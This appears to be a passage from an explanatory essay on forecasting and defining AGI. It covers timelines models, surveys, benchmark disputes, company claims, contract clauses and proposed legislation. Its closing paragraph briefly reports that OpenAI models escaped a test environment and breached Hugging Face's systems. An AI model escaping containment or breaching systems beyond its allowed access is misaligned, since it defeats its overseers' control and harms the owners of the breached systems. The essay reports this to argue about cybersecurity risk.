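| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

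The biggest change came on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

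The main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their August model had put the chance of this by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

Making progress 1.7 times as fast is harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power. Under the formula in Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's argument, with computing power unchanged, that speedup would take the equivalent of about 2.9 times as many researchers if s is 1, and about 3.4 times as many if s is 0.7.

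The group then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and filtering the simulations to match a slower pace in May 2026 also gave later dates.

This is serious evidence, but it depends heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end AI's share of the speed-up would be modest. Filtering also selects unusual simulations, which is a problem if the model failed because its structure was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not reach a firm conclusion about why it failed. The forecast also has to be reconciled with the tests of autumn 2026, in which the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees and often showed poor research judgment.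 A year may be enough to fix these weaknesses, but they would have to be fixed within weeks or months for a superhuman researcher to arrive in early 2027.

The December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, partly because the group had corrected a bug and lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before automating coding. If METR is right, the corrected model underestimated that speedup.

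Other modellers doubt that such detail helps. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It notes that changing one of those 33, which controls whether longer time horizons become easier to reach, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### Prediction sites, panels and surveys

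Metaculus, a website where many people forecast the same questions, tries to avoid arguments about AGI by listing concrete tests. To meet the criteria in its long-running question on general AI, a system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who try to expose it, score well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car. An AI could therefore take over every remote job and still fail because it lacked a good enough robot. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combined estimate from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The combined estimate is a useful sign of opinion, but if the underlying questions differ, there is no single test for whether it came true.

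The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey that also tracks the public's beliefs. In its best-known result, the experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress, and their average answer was 23%. Many readers would take that figure for the probability of the scenario. The institute corrected its report after criticism, as an update under *Introducing LEAP* records.

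The share of experts expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. Two experts could both answer 23% for different reasons. One might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and no chance that anyone does otherwise. The method avoids the need for an objective judge of a vague scenario, but the answer depends on how experts will use words in 2030.

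AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. It asked some participants when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps "occupation" made respondents picture a surgeon or a judge, and the trust those jobs involve, while "task" made them picture something small. Answers also changed depending on whether respondents estimated the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability.

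The task estimate also changed over time. It had been 2060 only a year earlier, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two wordings and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents researchers' beliefs more fairly than either median because it shows how little they agreed.

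| Source and date | Threshold | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, December 2025 | AGI, by the sites' own criteria | 50% by 2030 |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
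| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the forecasts' thresholds and in when they were made, rather than from disagreement about AI. The two survey figures predate almost every result that the other forecasters in this table could take into account.

### Which forecasts have come due

The clearest test so far concerns famous mathematical problems. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, with a median of about 2054. AI solved one of the seven problems in September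 2026, almost three decades before that median date, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof, so that proof alone would not resolve a forecasting question that excluded human help.

Few other forecasters did better. Todd had given the event a 7% chance by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

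Forecasts of measurable quantities have usually missed by less. These are the median answers to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, given around the start of 2025, and the actual results at the end of that year.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
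| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters expected too little revenue and too much public concern. They were also less successful with thresholds. Besides the void question about persuasion, the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in three other areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a standard measure, averages the squared differences between forecasts and results, so lower is better:

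(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to show that anyone forecasts badly, which illustrates how little a short list of thresholds can establish.

Over the following year, forecasts of quantities were also too low. Todd, who joined the expert panel in August 2025, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP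 or employment.

The AI 2027 scenario can be checked in a different way, because it gave figures for many dates along the way. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the range was 70% to 90%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of AI software research was only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The November estimate then put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario. The grade therefore depends heavily on which measures it includes, even though all of them are numerical.

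Older forecasts of human-level AI are harder to grade because most are not yet due. One exception is the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010. He later changed the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks his general method, which compares computing power with the brain's, has a surprisingly good record. That may be true even though his 2010 forecast was wrong.

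### Forecasting quantities instead

A threshold forecast has only two possible outcomes, and it often takes many years to learn which one occurred. If someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, nothing that happens in 2028 can prove them wrong, and even the result in 2034 would barely test the forecast, since 50% allows for either outcome. Forecasts of revenue or coding uplift can be checked every few months, and the size of each error shows how much to adjust the next forecast. Nobody has to decide whether a discovery was "major" to check them, either.

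This argument is strong for the near term. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons if the data existed, and METR also favours such direct measures. Much of the November forecast by Kokotajlo's group relies on measurements that became available only in 2026.

Quantities have their own traps. Todd admits that he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can hide rapid improvement. Trends can also lead to absurd results. In late 2025 the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. Continuing that growth for six years gives

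$20 billion × 4.1⁶ ≈ $95 trillion

which is close to the output of the entire world economy. Every earlier technology industry stopped growing at such rates long before that point.

Accurate short-term forecasts may not settle the long-term dispute. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the year's questions, with no statistically significant difference. People can also expect the same scores but disagree about how strongly those scores indicate progress towards such machines. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Erdil, who thinks it is decades away.

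A forecaster who wants to predict when a threshold will be crossed has to decide what value of the measured quantity corresponds to it. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months, and he could not have determined which figure was right by measuring time horizons.

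## How the thresholds are used in public argument, contracts and law

Companies usually announce that AI has crossed a threshold without an agreed test for the claim or anyone appointed to judge it. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

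### The "AGI era"

Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that he now thought it had come in pieces, and that people could reasonably call Astra the first. He put most weight on Astra's ability to use a computer much as a person does, such as by filling in forms, editing spreadsheets and working in design software. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

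The most striking result at the launch was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. Players must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in few moves. Ordinary people can solve all the games, but two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, had scored below 1% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran Astra in two set-ups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, among others:

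| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's own set-up and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its best standard score by 34 points, so memory mattered much more than thinking time. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

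OpenAI had complained in July about the standard set-up, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After each move the software threw away Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The complaint seems fair, because human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

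ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, but it declined to call Astra AGI. It thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, and it said when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The argument about the two set-ups therefore matters less than the coverage suggested, because 99.9% in both would not have proved that Astra was AGI. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* also listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

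Brockman's claim is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The launch post reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two tests of practical work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* adds that OpenAI left out one of its own benchmarks of economic work. This evidence doesn't establish Brockman's claim, but it doesn't disprove it either, because the percentages don't show how people would do on the same tests.

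OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the Australian technology site Information Age. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, agreed with the description but thought the term had some meaning for OpenAI, which had to raise money and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Moving the goalposts

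Walsh also said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Enthusiasts call this moving the goalposts, which means replacing a test with a harder one as soon as AI passes it. The charge has some history behind it. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines after every advance, including the programs that won at chess and Go.

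Raising a threshold after a system meets it can be justified. The computer that beat the world chess champion could do little else, which showed that chess was a poor test of general ability. Critics are correcting a mistake when they can point to a system that passes the old test but plainly lacks the ability it was meant to measure. The change looks more like evasion if they object to the old test only after a system passes it, or if most people would fail the new one.

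ARC Prize's series does well by this standard. In November 2026 a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first ARC test and 2.55% on the third. A system can therefore solve nearly all the original puzzles and still do very badly in an unfamiliar game, so the foundation had good reason to add a harder test that people can pass. The underlying objection dates back to at least 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts François Chollet's argument that year that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data.

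Walsh's challenge is a fair reply to anyone who says that Astra matches every human cognitive ability, because one counterexample would refute that claim. It would be useless as a general test of AGI, because somebody can always find another failure, and a single failure doesn't show a lack of general intelligence, just as a colour-blind adult who sorts crayons worse than a child is still generally intelligent.

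Companies can also make thresholds easier to meet. OpenAI objected to the ARC set-up after a low score, which is suspicious, but it named a specific fault and published a remedy that others could try. Brockman replaced "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" with a sense that the era has begun, which is harder to defend because he identified no fault in the older definition.

### The argument that AGI had already arrived

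Seven months before Astra's release, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in Nature that AGI already existed. They were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.
2. Individual people count as generally intelligent, although each of them makes mistakes and none can do everything.
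3. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge AI in the same way.
4. Judged like that, current language models qualify.

For the last step, they sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argue that models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would be unfair because hardly any human reaches it.

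Their best point is that many people who deny that AI is generally intelligent compare it with an ideal expert who never errs, a standard no individual would meet.

Critics mostly attacked the third premise. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that people know language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and so don't need intelligence to explain what the models do. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin recalled an old counterexample. An enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could in principle hold a conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent.

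Maudlin's example shows that something can behave intelligently without being intelligent. But Vannacci's rule seems too strict, because a complete explanation of how neurons work would then count against human intelligence too. Neither objection matters much to an employer, who wants to know whether the bookkeeping will be correct.

Daniel Story raised a more practical difficulty in the same discussion. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they reject critics' examples of tasks that involve controlling a body, saying that requiring these would be biased towards humans. In effect, this excludes tasks that AI can't do. The fourth premise has a similar weakness, because olympiad and doctoral problems are a small sample of "almost all" cognitive tasks, and models that excelled at them were still failing at ordinary office work.

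### A bet and a checklist

A bet can prevent both sides from moving the goalposts by fixing the terms in advance. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made one on December 30, 2024. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, explain, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- Four are tasks for ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing a short biography without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game.
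- Two need an expert: writing a legal brief without made-up cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: Pulitzer-calibre books, an Oscar-calibre screenplay, a paradigm-shifting discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Those odds favor Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

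Even if AI manages the first six tasks, Brundage still needs two of the last four. Converting proofs now looks achievable, since Claude wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, though the clarified rule requires success on all 20 of 20 papers. He would then need AI to produce a prize-worthy book or screenplay, or a paradigm shift, with little or no human help. The outcome may depend on how the judges interpret a phrase like "Pulitzer-caliber".

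When Huang announced AGI, Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition, and referred to the ten tasks. The consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Marcus helped develop *A Definition of AGI*, which compares AI with a well-educated adult, and then shifted to much harder criteria.

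The bet was already 20 months old, so Marcus did not invent the tasks in response to Astra. But Forrester is right that several of them demand far more than general intelligence, since most generally intelligent people couldn't write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. The bet also gives Marcus's argument less support than it needs, because he and Brundage agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, and a system that succeeds at fewer could still be general.

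Checklists allow more room for judgement. In *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, Thompson (2024) lists 50 signs of superintelligence and adds evidence for them as it appears. In November 2026 he logged a report that 48 AI agents had searched laser scans of Mexican jungle overnight and found an unrecorded Maya site. Mexico's archaeology institute had said it didn't know of the site. On November 11 Thompson withdrew the evidence because archaeologists had mapped the site in a 2025 paper that the agents missed.

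Thompson handled the error well, leaving the entry visible with the date and the reason. But a correct rule would have excluded the evidence from the start. He had filed a ruined pyramid under "first new discovery", which his list defines as a new theoretical concept, and it doesn't fit that definition. The list also includes faster-than-light travel, which physics may forbid, so an AI could surpass all of humanity without ever completing the list.

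### Company targets

In October 2025, Altman publicly announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said that the company might completely fail to meet these targets but that the public should know its plans.

The first deadline has passed, and whether OpenAI met it depends on what an intern has to do. Axios reported that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. In the research trials by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch AI, models performed like an intern whose work somebody checks closely, but not like one who can take a project to a sound conclusion. Altman attached no public test to the target, so OpenAI and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether the company met it.

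Executives' predictions with specific dates have a poor record where someone has tracked them. By mid-August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known forecasts and counted one success, a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. These forecasts are a tiny sample, chosen from the most prominent claims.

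Amodei's prediction may have been wrong mainly about timing and scope. According to Thompson, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the changes merged into its core code, with human guidance. That is about a year later than Amodei predicted, and it covers only one company, which is also among the most likely to reach that level first.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft's licence under its agreement with OpenAI once excluded anything made after OpenAI's board declared that AGI had been achieved. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A court could apply that test more easily than a test of intelligence, but it would exclude a highly intelligent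 system that lost money and might include a very profitable chatbot.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, but Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel verified one. Some terms still depended on the panel's decision, including how long OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies changed the deal again, so that those payments would run to 2030 regardless of technical progress.

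The companies had thus mostly replaced a disputed threshold with dates, which don't require a panel to interpret. This may be why Brockman, OpenAI's president, could speak so freely in September. Two years earlier, the same words might have started a legal dispute over billions of dollars.

### Thresholds in safety policies

The threshold with the most practical effect on Astra was the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets levels of dangerous ability and the precautions for each. Astra was the first model to reach this level, which is unrelated to AGI. Axios describes it as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

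OpenAI based the rating partly on expert assessments in which Astra, with its safeguards off, used previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened web browsers. The company had delayed the release for more safety testing after seeing that the model might reach this level. It then limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, and the public version refuses to write working attacks.

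This threshold is more useful than AGI because it covers one kind of ability and reaching it has consequences. Its weakness is that OpenAI writes, applies and can change the rule, as it did in 2025 when it dropped persuasion from the framework. Outsiders had little power to object before the release. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the US government's review of new models is voluntary, and that the European Commission can use its evaluation powers only once a model is on the market.

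### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would put such thresholds into law. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, Reason magazine reported in November.

Including precursors makes sense because regulators might act too late if the law applied only once a system was superintelligent, and they would have no practical way to test whether it could beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts. But a trait that appears early enough to serve as a warning may also appear in products people already use. Reason argued that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Its drafters have to choose between a broad ban that catches some ordinary systems and a narrower ban that might miss a dangerous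 system.

Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That phrase also needs a definition. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that it could describe a program that tries many small changes to a model and keeps those that help, which developers have had for years. It could also describe AI that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. Anthropic's use of Claude to write most of its code falls somewhere in between, and a court would need to know whether the ban covers it.

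### Whether a laboratory milestone can mark the moment of change

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology together, think that people who argue over such moments are focusing on the wrong thing. Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers in Seoul in July 2026 that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He divides AI's effect on the economy into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganization of work. A laboratory can complete only the first, and he expects the last to take decades.

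Narayanan's main example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came some 40 years later, after they had rearranged whole factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. He sees the same pattern in software, where he estimates that writing code was only about a third of the job. AI has made that third faster, but deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result take as long as before.

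He also offers a reason other than habit for slow adoption. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is useful because a manager can give it those tasks. An agent that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on everything gets the same benchmark score but needs constant checking.

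Later results count against one part of the case. Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that people associate with great science, apart from a few exceptions in narrow areas. The 3SUM result and the Riemann proof came within the next five months. So far, the employment data support his argument about jobs, which does not depend on the claim about science.

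The best reply is that past adaptation was slow because people had to do it. A sufficiently capable AI could rewrite a firm's software, plan the new workflow and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. There is a hint of this in Thompson's log, which records that Anthropic went from merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, and replaced the standard tool for tracking such changes with one that Claude had largely built. But an AI company reorganizing its own programming is an unusually easy case, with no regulators or reluctant customers, so it is weak evidence about hospitals or banks. Narayanan himself allows that recursive self-improvement could break the historical pattern.

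His argument is weakest for harm. A firm has to reorganize before it gains much from AI, but an attacker only needs a model that can break into the firm's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems without any industry having to adapt first. So although a declaration of AGI is a poor guide to when employment will change, the cybersecurity danger can begin as soon as a model crosses a threshold in the laboratory.
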